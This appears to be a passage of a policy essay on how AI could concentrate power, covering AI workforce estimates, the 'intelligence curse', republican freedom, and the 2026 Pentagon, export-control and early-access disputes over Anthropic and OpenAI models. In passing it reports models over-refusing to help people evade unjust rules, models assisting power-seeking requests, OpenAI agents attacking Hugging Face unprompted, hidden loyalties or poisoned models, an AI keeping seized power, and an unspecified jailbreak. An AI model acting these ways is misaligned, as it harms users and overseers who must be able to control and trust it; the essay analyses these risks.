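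The range is so wide because nobody knows how much computing a human brain does. Forethought uses estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, and assumes that the AI of 2030 will get as much out of each operation as a brain does. Multiplying the number of copies by the operations per second each one needs implies about 10²³ operations per second. That would take roughly 100 million H100 chips running at full speed, a thousand times as many as a normal frontier cluster had in 2026. However, chips are getting faster, and a company can own several clusters.

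The estimate depends most on the assumption about efficiency. If AI needed a thousand times as many operations as a brain for the same work, the estimate would fall to between 5,000 and 50 million workers. Even the original low figure of 5 million is only a quarter of the roughly 20 million people who work in research and development worldwide. That many AI workers could still outnumber the human specialists in a narrow field such as military research, and Forethought adds that greater skill might multiply their output tenfold or more. They could also think faster than people, but with a fixed supply of chips, a project would have to run fewer of them at that speed.

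For a would-be ruler, the number of AI workers matters less than which people they can replace. If soldiers refused to leave their barracks, a few thousand reliable military robots might be able to take their place, but fifty million AI analysts could not.

### A state that does not need its taxpayers

Citizens could also lose influence over their government without anyone plotting to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have served their people largely because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. States have a reason to build schools when they want skilled workers, and to extend the vote when they want a motivated army. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, those reasons would weaken.

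Oil has already had a similar effect in some countries. Rentier states, which live on income from a resource instead of taxing their people, often do worse for their citizens than countries with varied economies, a pattern known as the resource curse. *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series from 2025, applies the idea to AI. It predicts that governments and companies will stop investing in people once people no longer bring in money. It also predicts that AI will be worse than oil, because oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop something else, and because an oil state still needs people to pump the oil, guard the wells and run the ministries.

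The essays include a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014 both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources, and each had a single autocratic ruler throughout. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Resource money evidently does not determine how a state treats its people. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's did. By that reasoning, a government with automated surveillance and police would have less reason to spend on welfare, because it would have much less to fear from a revolt.

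Norway is the encouraging case, with a fund worth over $300,000 for each citizen, but it was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. The essays cite a 2019 study in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already strongly democratic did not. A reader commenting on the series' post on the forum LessWrong, *The Intelligence Curse*, objects that Norway and Congo, another of its examples, differ in too many ways to prove anything about institutions. That objection is fair, and it makes Oman and Equatorial Guinea the better comparison. A study summarised by Princeton University also finds that regions with more human and social capital before extraction are more likely to escape the curse, but that an economic shock can push even a diversified region into dependence that is hard to escape.

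So the established democracies would start in a better position than most oil states did, but they could lose it. *The Intelligence Curse* suggests tracking the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on companies. That share was 11.5 per cent in the average rich country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 per cent of government revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If the corporate share rose towards those levels because of taxes on AI companies, governments would depend less on everyone else.

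Elections might continue even if citizens lost much of their influence. In the milder future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, citizens still vote and services may even improve, but politicians rely on AI to draft laws and explain them, and protest achieves little because the state can run without the protesters. Power could pass to AI systems that nobody effectively directs, rather than to a small group. That would be a different problem from a dictatorship, and perhaps harder to see coming.

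*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while AI erodes the economy and politics around it. This is a real gap, because chip factories need customers, electricity and political order, and a society losing these might not be able to finish automating itself. But the objection is weaker where a state stays rich and orderly while ordinary people lose their influence, as some oil states have.

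### Power that nobody abuses

Suppose none of this happens, and the only company with a frontier model has an honest, generous chief executive and lets anyone use the model cheaply. It is not obvious that this would harm anyone.

On one common view of freedom, people are free if no one interferes with what they choose. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin pictured a free choice as a set of open doors. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), the Princeton philosopher Philip Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can shut any door at will but leaves them all open. People may go where they like, but only because the doorkeeper lets them. Pettit calls this domination and thinks it makes them unfree. His view is called republican after the Roman republic, whose citizens contrasted a free person with a slave.

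The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the example of a slave who learns to read his master's moods and so gets fewer orders. His life improves, but it would be odd to say he is becoming free. A business that depended on the only good AI model might likewise learn to please the company that owned the model.

*Digital Domination* (2025), which applies Pettit's theory to AI, quotes his three conditions for domination: one party can interfere with another, can do so at will and with impunity, and can do so in choices the other is in a position to make. Even a generous monopolist meets the first condition, because whoever holds the weights can cut off a user or change what the model tells them. Whether the second is met depends on the law. A company that had to justify a cut-off in court and pay for a wrongful one would be less able to interfere at will and with impunity,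 even if its boss were unpleasant.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) also reserves the serious complaint for interference with basic liberties, the choices people need to live well in their society. He notes that these change with technology. For most people in 2026, losing the best model is a nuisance because it means using a slightly older one. If they needed the best model to hold a job or deal with the tax office, its owner would have power over their basic liberties. Pettit's test is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A journalist who could not work without a monopolist's model would have good reason for fear or deference when writing about the monopolist, even if the monopolist had never punished anyone.

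On this account, the problem can be solved only by limiting the power itself, because a promise to behave well or a better chief executive would leave that power unchecked. Some powerful bodies are still acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is the Federal Reserve, which has wide discretion but has to answer for how it pursues publicly known goals. A government AI project could pass the same test, but only if courts and the legislature could overrule it in practice as well as on paper.

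Some philosophers, including Robert Goodin and Ian Carter, reply that freedom from domination is just another way of describing safety from interference. They would see nothing to object to in a monopolist who was certain never to abuse the power. Republican theorists answer that a slave with a reliably kind master is still a slave. This disagreement matters less for AI policy than it might seem, because nobody can be certain that the monopolist, let alone a successor, would never abuse the power.

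Niko Kolodny, whose criticism Pettit answers in the 2026 paper, thinks the deeper wrong is to rank below another person, which happens only if the people involved are aware of the difference in power. If an executive secretly controlled the army's AI through hidden loyalties, Pettit would say that the citizens were already unfree, while Kolodny would say that they were not yet anyone's inferiors. Pettit's answer is more convincing here because the secrecy is much of what makes the power dangerous.

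Simpson (2017) raises a more awkward criticism in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*. To be free of domination by the government, the people must be strong enough to resist it, but then they could also crush any individual. If Simpson is right, dividing control of AI among many hands would not end domination, because enough of those hands could combine against someone. Lovett and Pettit reject the charge in *Preserving Republican Freedom*. Pettit's standard also weakens the criticism, because it requires adequate protection rather than complete protection. Thousands of officials, judges and voters are much harder to turn against one person than a single executive is.

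### Rivals, factories and refusals

A company with a dangerous model may face competitors with models nearly as good. Those competitors could inspect the company's products for hidden loyalties and sell the same abilities to the people it was trying to overpower. Forethought agrees that the danger is much greater when there is only one leading project.

But a small lead might grow, because a gap of a few months matters more as progress speeds up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that the leader could use a temporary advantage to buy up scarce materials or sites for power stations before others saw their value.

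Competition between AI companies also does more to stop a company executive from escaping democratic checks than to stop a president. Anthropic can watch OpenAI, but both are subject to the same government, and if a president could give orders to every American company, it would not matter which one was ahead.

Another objection is that software alone can't occupy a capital, and weapons take factories, materials and time to build. This is a strong objection to the most extreme of Forethought's scenarios, in which a company secretly builds a drone army, because the company would first need a huge base of robots and factories that the state had somehow left alone. The objection is much weaker if the state has already automated its own forces, since the plotters then need only to control them. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from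 intervening. And a leader who dismantles democratic checks from inside the government needs no new weapons. The pace of military automation and who can give the machines orders therefore matter more than how fast anyone could build an army from nothing.

AI models might refuse to help a few people escape democratic checks. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, includes an absolute rule against helping any group seize illegitimate and extreme control over society, the military or the economy. The rule is supposed to apply even when the request comes from Anthropic. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the California Law Review, quotes the constitution's comparison of a model that refuses with a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters.

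Tests suggest that such refusals are unreliable. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) sent 24 American and Chinese models requests for help in gaining power at someone else's expense. On average, the models refused 23.6 per cent of them. They refused 13.8 per cent when the loser was an individual and 41.3 per cent when it was a whole society, but even then they usually gave at least some help. Across all the requests that involved gaining or removing power, refusal rates ranged from 1 per cent for the most compliant model to 35 per cent for the strictest. The study switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and its requests named a goal but no means, so a model asked to take part in an actual coup might behave better. It might also behave worse if somebody split the job into harmless-looking pieces.

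Refusal can also favour whoever is already in charge. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) asked models to help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models refused 75.4 per cent of the time, and in most cases they discussed what was wrong with the rule. The two studies used different models and requests, so their figures are not directly comparable. But a model that helps an official take power and then refuses to help citizens evade that official's decrees would be worse than no check at all.

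The larger weakness is that a company can rewrite its own rules. Lawfare observes that a real constitution limits rulers to protect the people they rule, which Anthropic's document is not meant to do. A model's values are also easier to change than a soldier's conscience, because whoever holds the weights can retrain the model or run a version without safeguards, as the British and American testing institutes have done for good reasons.

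Someone who uses AI to seize power might not be able to control it. A comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a post about a report by the same team, argues that a coup plotter would have to trust the AI with power while having few people left to watch over it. An AI with its own aims could then keep the power it had seized. That risk might make a sensible plotter hesitate, but it is also a danger to everyone else.

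### Too few hands or too many

Giving the most capable AI to everyone would also be risky, because terrorists depend on other people too. A group that wants a biological weapon needs trained scientists, and most scientists would refuse or call the police. Replacing those scientists with AI would remove that check, just as replacing soldiers with AI would remove a check on a president. Terrorists also do not need to govern afterwards, so even a very small group could do great harm.

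Whether exclusive or wide access is more dangerous depends on the ability. Political strategy, persuasion and legal analysis are dangerous mostly when only one side has them. If all the parties have an excellent strategist, none gains much over the others, and Forethought thinks that sharing these abilities publicly is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Biological weapons become more dangerous with every additional user, because a second group that can start an epidemic does nothing to restrain the first. Hacking is in between. Wide access helps attackers until defenders have repaired their systems, and after that secrecy mostly helps whoever still has an ability that others lack.

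*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentration nor wide diffusion of AI is automatically safe, and that the result depends on whether the people in charge are accountable and others can contest their decisions. Limiting who may use a model is different from limiting who may make decisions about it. For example, a regulator could restrict a model that can design viruses to a hundred vetted laboratories, chosen under published rules, with a court hearing appeals. Nobody would have exclusive control even though few people had access. Conversely, millions of people could use a model every day while one executive or official kept the power to cut any of them off.

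## How have American officials used their power over AI companies?

Between February and July 2026, American officials banned Anthropic from military work, cut foreigners off from its two best models, and began choosing which organisations could use new models early. They used procurement law for the ban and export law for the cut-off. They relied mostly on the companies' voluntary cooperation to choose the early users. Congress passed no new law for any of this.

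### The Pentagon asks for "all lawful uses"

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024. Its terms with Anthropic allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce them. While the limits were in place, the department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a contract worth up to $200 million.

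That autumn the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued in emails that Claude could not yet run lethal weapons reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. By his account, "lawful" uses include the bulk purchases of citizens' data that he wants to end.

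Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, and so a danger to national security, and stop it from working with the department, its contractors or any other agency. Or he might treat it as essential to national security and make it provide Claude without limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

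### When did the ban begin?

Some accounts date the designation to February and others to March, because it happened in stages. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 pm the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

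The formal steps came the following week. Emil Michael, the undersecretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page memo of reasons on 2 March. Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and the notice reached the company on 4 March, as Anthropic (2026) also states in its appeal brief. The best single date for the designation is therefore 3 March, although it was announced on 27 February. The courts differ only on the date of the order to remove Claude from the department's systems within 180 days. The California court gives 5 March and the appeals court in Washington gives 6 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

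Hegseth announced the decision on a Friday without first giving Anthropic a hearing, and his staff didn't write down the reasons until the following Monday. In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and said the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days later, he emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said they were "very close".

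### Two laws and opposite rulings

Hegseth had used two procurement laws at once. Section 3252, which dates from 2010, covers the Pentagon's most sensitive computer systems. Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges to its use go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic sued over both actions on 9 March, filing one case in California and one in Washington.

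The courts reached opposite results partly because the laws define supply-chain risk differently, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains.

| | Section 3252, California | Section 4713, D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage, maliciously add a function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | sabotage, maliciously add a function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
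| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did officials punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, they acted over a contract dispute |
| Did they owe it a hearing beforehand? | Yes | No, a later one was enough |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 25 September, by 2 to 1 |

Rita Lin, the judge in California, found that the government had largely abandoned its original argument, that Anthropic could switch Claude off in the middle of an operation. Anthropic cannot access a copy of Claude that the Pentagon is running. The government then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. But the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test every new version before they use it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

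It is reasonable to worry about a poisoned version, which is much like the hidden loyalties in Forethought's report on coups. But that worry applies to every company that sells AI to the military, so it cannot explain why only Anthropic got the label. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic.

In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas accepted a broader version of the government's argument. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks. The majority held that this training "manipulates" the product, and that the department could reasonably fear more such training. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but wrote that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

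Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should mean something deceptive or hostile, as the words around it do, and warned that the government could now blacklist any contractor for enforcing lawful terms that officials disliked. National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay. Such a company could "deny" the government its product, so it might count as a supply-chain risk. If so, officials could exclude almost any cloud company they chose.

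The courts also disagreed about motive. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", which supports Lin's finding of retaliation. But the department had tolerated Anthropic's public advocacy for years and removed Claude only after the company refused its terms. The contract dispute can explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why Hegseth told every military contractor to stop dealing with Anthropic even on work unrelated to the military. Lin found that nothing in section 3252 let him do that.

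### Where the case stood in December

The two rulings leave Anthropic partly banned. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Lin's ruling blocks the wider boycott and stops agencies from carrying out Trump's order to drop Anthropic, but it doesn't require anyone to buy Claude.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would grant the rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018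 in which it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

Anthropic quickly won a suspension of some of the measures against it, but not all. Judge Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March, 17 days after the company sued. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 ban. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The section 4713 ban therefore applied for more than six months before the court ruled on whether it was lawful.

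Anthropic could afford to wait for a ruling. More than a hundred business customers told it they were worried about the designation, and it feared losing billions of dollars in revenue. But the majority noted that its reported valuation had passed $900 billion since the ban. A small supplier facing the same designation might have given in before any court ruled.

### A jailbreak report and a Friday letter

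The export order of 12 June came from a different department, Commerce. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, describes how it reportedly began. Security researchers at Amazon found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5 and Mythos 5, meaning to get past the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Within about 24 hours, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model.

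It is unclear whether anyone outside Amazon checked the finding before Lutnick acted. Amazon develops its own AI models, so it was reporting a competitor, but it is also one of the partners Anthropic chose for early access to Mythos. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company considered the weakness minor and common to other models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

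The letter covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, so Anthropic's foreign engineers would have needed a government licence to use models they had helped build. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, but did not mention Fable 5. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so the more dangerous version returned first. This makes sense if officials cared mainly about who the users were, because they could vet a short list of American organisations that run critical infrastructure, but not everyone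 with a Fable 5 subscription.

The department withdrew the whole directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. The shutdown had lasted 18 days.

A company that receives such a letter can apply for a licence, negotiate or sue. Anthropic negotiated, while its customer Legion LegalTech sued on 23 June, arguing that no law authorised the directive. The department withdrew the directive a week later, which probably left the court little to decide.

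### Is using a hosted model an export?

Lutnick cited two legal powers in his letter, which Mayer Brown explains. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when goods or technology might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

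Both powers apply to exports, and lawyers doubt that using a hosted model counts as one. When a doctor in Lyon sends Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on the company's servers, and only the answer goes to France. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the department wrote that using other software remotely is not an export if the user receives no source code or controlled technology. As with the November rule on renting chips abroad, Congress has a pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would be unnecessary if the department already had this power.

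It is also unclear whether a model counts as "technology" under export law. The term covers information that someone needs to develop, produce or use another controlled item. The drawings for a missile engine qualify because an engineer needs them to build the engine. The letter did not name any such item that someone would need Fable 5 to develop, produce or use. An earlier Biden administration rule had controlled the weights of some models, but nobody had controlled a model as a whole.

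The military-intelligence regulation names particular countries, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreigner, whatever the country or purpose. Just Security also regarded the breadth of the June letter as unprecedented, noting that the department normally sends such letters about chips, chipmaking equipment and specific buyers, often in China.

The government could answer that if a model writes working attack code for a foreign user, that code might itself be controlled technology, even though the model's weights are never transferred. This argument would support controls on certain answers, or on a model that gives them readily, but it would be a weak reason to stop a Canadian law firm from using a model to summarise contracts. No court settled the question before the department withdrew the letter, so officials could make the same claim again.

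### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which set out a much gentler procedure. Under the order, agencies must develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic spying and code-breaking service, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

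Developers of such models may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. They may also work with the government to choose those partners. Both steps are voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence for releasing a model.

Another part of the order, on defence, creates a clearinghouse where government and industry can share information about software flaws and set priorities for fixing them. It also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. Kapoor and Narayanan feared that understaffed organisations like these would miss the benefit of a head start.

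The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order did not define a covered frontier model or provide new money. It also notes that a voluntary system has gaps if a major developer stays out, and warns that collecting sensitive details of the best models in government systems would create a target for hackers. Agencies had until 1 August to write the framework that would fill in the order's details.

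### Who chooses the trusted partners?

Officials were influencing releases before that deadline. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, another developer, evidently OpenAI, announced that at the government's request it was releasing its new models only to a small group of partners, and had told the government who they were. In *Locked Down*, an essay on the government's growing control of AI, Anton Leicht writes that officials told OpenAI to hold back its GPT-5.6 models and stopped Anthropic from giving more organisations access to Mythos.

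Two people told CNBC that by mid-July the White House was deciding who got early access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relays their account that Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak programmes needed government approval for their partner lists. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

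It is hard to tell how voluntarily the companies submitted their lists. No law required it, but Anthropic had just lost its two best models for 18 days, and any developer could see that it might get a similar letter from Lutnick. A company in that position may agree to a request it would otherwise have refused.

The framework might have answered some of these questions, but the administration declined to publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. Outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described partner status as perhaps one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America.

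A company left off the list has almost no way to object. The executive order gives nobody a right to sue, and a rejected bank could hardly show that officials had broken rules it had never seen. Anthropic, by contrast, could challenge the formal determination it received from the Pentagon.

This is close to exclusive control, because a few officials can decide who uses the most capable models, using undisclosed criteria. But the control is incomplete, because the companies still decide whether to offer a model at all. The choice of partners also matters mainly until the model goes on public sale, although a bank that officials leave out still loses its head start on repairs.

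### The task force and the accord

At the end of September, Trump hosted the heads of AI companies at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord. The accord would in effect leave the industry to police itself, according to the Associated Press in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with officials choosing the industry's early customers.

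A few days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, which Clayton leads. Its members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic. Fortune reports that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its recommendations are due within 120 days, which would be around the start of February 2027 if the deadline runs from the group's creation.

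### What the government can say for itself

Officials were responding to real dangers. Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws, and OpenAI's agents later attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Foreign intelligence services would want such tools. Even Mayer Brown, which doubts the legal basis of the June letter, accepts that the public record supports fears about foreign military intelligence.

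Speed and secrecy can also be reasonable. If a jailbreak really does unlock a model's hacking ability, delay gives attackers more time, and publishing the details would teach them the method. The June letter lasted less than three weeks, and officials relaxed it in stages as they learned more. That is roughly how an emergency measure should work, although officials should have told the company what the emergency was.

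The government's best argument in the Pentagon dispute is that voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Thayer (2026) makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He agrees with Lin that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking "national security", and that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to letting a supplier the military depends on keep control over lawful military uses. An army does need to know that its tools will work, and it would be strange for a company to decide in the middle of a war which lawful orders its software will carry out.

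This is a good reason for the Pentagon to reject Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to punish the company for saying no. Nobody in the case disputes the Pentagon's right to change suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do so. The elected government also includes Congress, which had not voted on autonomous weapons contracts, on foreigners' use of hosted models or on the list of trusted partners.

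### Secrecy, unequal treatment and missing law

Some critics of the June letter take the security risk seriously. Rasser, who does not assume that the government's technical case was wrong, objects that one company's unpublished claim about another could shut down two models around the world with no standard way to test the claim. He also argues that industry influence is harder to resist without an AI regulator, though the usual worry is that industry would capture one. He wants Congress to set up a review agency, which a later section compares with other proposals.

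The complaint of unequal treatment has some support. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These sound like the two limits that got Anthropic banned. OpenAI's terms may be weaker in practice. Amodei evidently thought so, since he called its safety arrangements "safety theater" in a memo to staff. If they are weaker, the different treatment is easier to explain, but the department has accepted a promise that means less than the public might think.

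The government did not treat Anthropic consistently either. According to news reports that Lin cites, the NSA began using Mythos in April, while the Pentagon, its parent department, was calling the company an unacceptable security risk. On 3 September a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments from Lutnick (Curi 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). These conflicting decisions look more like disagreement within the government than a careful plan to control AI, but they give a company little idea of what it must do to stay in favour.

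Seventeen former national security officials, who had served under presidents of both parties, told the D.C. Circuit in October that the Pentagon had reached its conclusion first and found the reasons later. They also warned, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, that companies will stop building in safeguards if the Pentagon can blacklist them over any safeguard it dislikes. Losing those safeguards may be the most lasting harm, because a company that expects punishment for refusing is less likely to train its models to refuse an unlawful order.

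### Why Leicht expects the controls to stay

Leicht argues that controls like these will accumulate even if nobody plans it. Security officials ask whether someone might jailbreak a model, use its answers to copy it, or steal its weights. A company can honestly reply only that this is unlikely or would take time, which won't satisfy the officials. They impose a restriction, usually a drastic one. They soften it after protests, but part of it remains, and they add another after the next scare.

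The events of June and July fit this pattern. Lutnick's letter barred all foreigners, and he withdrew it within three weeks. But the companies had learned to consult officials before a release, and by mid-July the White House was reportedly approving their partner lists. Leicht thinks no sensible developer will again release a frontier model without asking officials first.

He expects early government access to have a similar effect. Once the NSA sees each model before anyone else, it can delay a release without forbidding it by taking longer over the tests. Because the tests are classified, outsiders cannot challenge the results. Intelligence agencies can then argue that only they know enough to make the decisions, which brings them more information and strengthens the argument the next time.

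The last step of Leicht's argument is more speculative. He thinks modern states have usually managed to control powerful technologies, and that encryption software was a rare exception because it was hard to contain. AI depends on large data centres and scarce chips, which are easier to monitor. A government with the best AI might also use it to track chips and detect rival projects, which would help it keep control of AI.

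There is evidence that government control over AI can loosen as well as tighten. The same administration scrapped the Biden-era limits on exporting model weights, and Lin struck down the broadest parts of the Pentagon's ban. China also limits what Washington can achieve, because the NSA has no say over who gets the next Chinese model. Leicht expects officials to respond by discouraging the use of Chinese open models through procurement rules and pressure on the companies that host them. That might work on large American firms, but it would do little about copies already running in other countries, such as Brazil.

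Leicht thinks people cannot stop this process but can slow it and spread the resulting power more widely. He wants civilian agencies to keep a role so that AI is not left entirely to the intelligence services. The Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, seemed close to closing before officials turned back to it for its expertise. He also wants Congress to pass a law soon, even a modest one, because a legislature acting in a panic tends to hand the executive more power. His example is the Patriot Act, which Congress passed weeks after the September 11 attacks.

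Leicht also places hope in outside experts. After the Hugging Face attack, two independent research groups, Redwood Research and METR, set out to determine what had gone wrong at OpenAI. If such groups become better at testing models than the NSA, agencies will find it harder to claim that only they can do it. Leicht would also add protection for whistleblowers and a body to investigate AI accidents, like the one that investigates plane crashes.

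He says less about courts, although a judge made the clearest reversal of 2026. A ruling against the Pentagon by the full D.C. Circuit would bind this administration and later ones. But a court can act only when someone sues. Anthropic did not sue over the June letter, and judges cannot review a White House request that a company quietly accepts.

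## How much power do the AI companies hold, and who can check them?

Anthropic restricted Mythos before any official did. In April 2026, two months before the export order, the company decided to keep the model from the public until it had safeguards for the most dangerous capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). No law required this, and nobody outside the company had to agree. It was probably a good decision, since Mythos could write working attacks as well as find flaws, but a company with this much discretion could also make a bad one.

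### What a company can decide alone

A leading AI company chooses its customers, sets the rules for what its models refuse, and decides which models to sell. It also controls most of what outsiders learn about the models it doesn't sell.

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows how these powers combine. In August OpenAI slowed the release because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold in its preparedness framework, its document on dangerous capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was then rewriting the framework, because most of it dated from 2023. Two weeks later the company said that Astra had reached the threshold in cybersecurity. It still planned to release the model broadly but would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic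 courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI had written the threshold, tested the model against it and decided how to respond to the result. By then the White House reportedly had a say in who the testers were, but not in where the threshold was set.

The rules on refusals affect many more people. When a company changes what its model will answer, the change reaches every user at once. A user who is refused usually can't tell whether the reason is a law, a safety policy or commercial caution.

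Outsiders know least about how companies use AI to build more AI. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the public relies almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by the companies for this information. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measurements that would help, such as the share of research spending that goes on equipment instead of people. It also proposes tracking whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research, and whether human oversight keeps pace.

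### Models that the public cannot use

In August Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2. Its staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for programming, generating data and long tasks that a model carries out by itself. The company had no plans to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It said it routinely trains exploratory versions that it never intends to sell.

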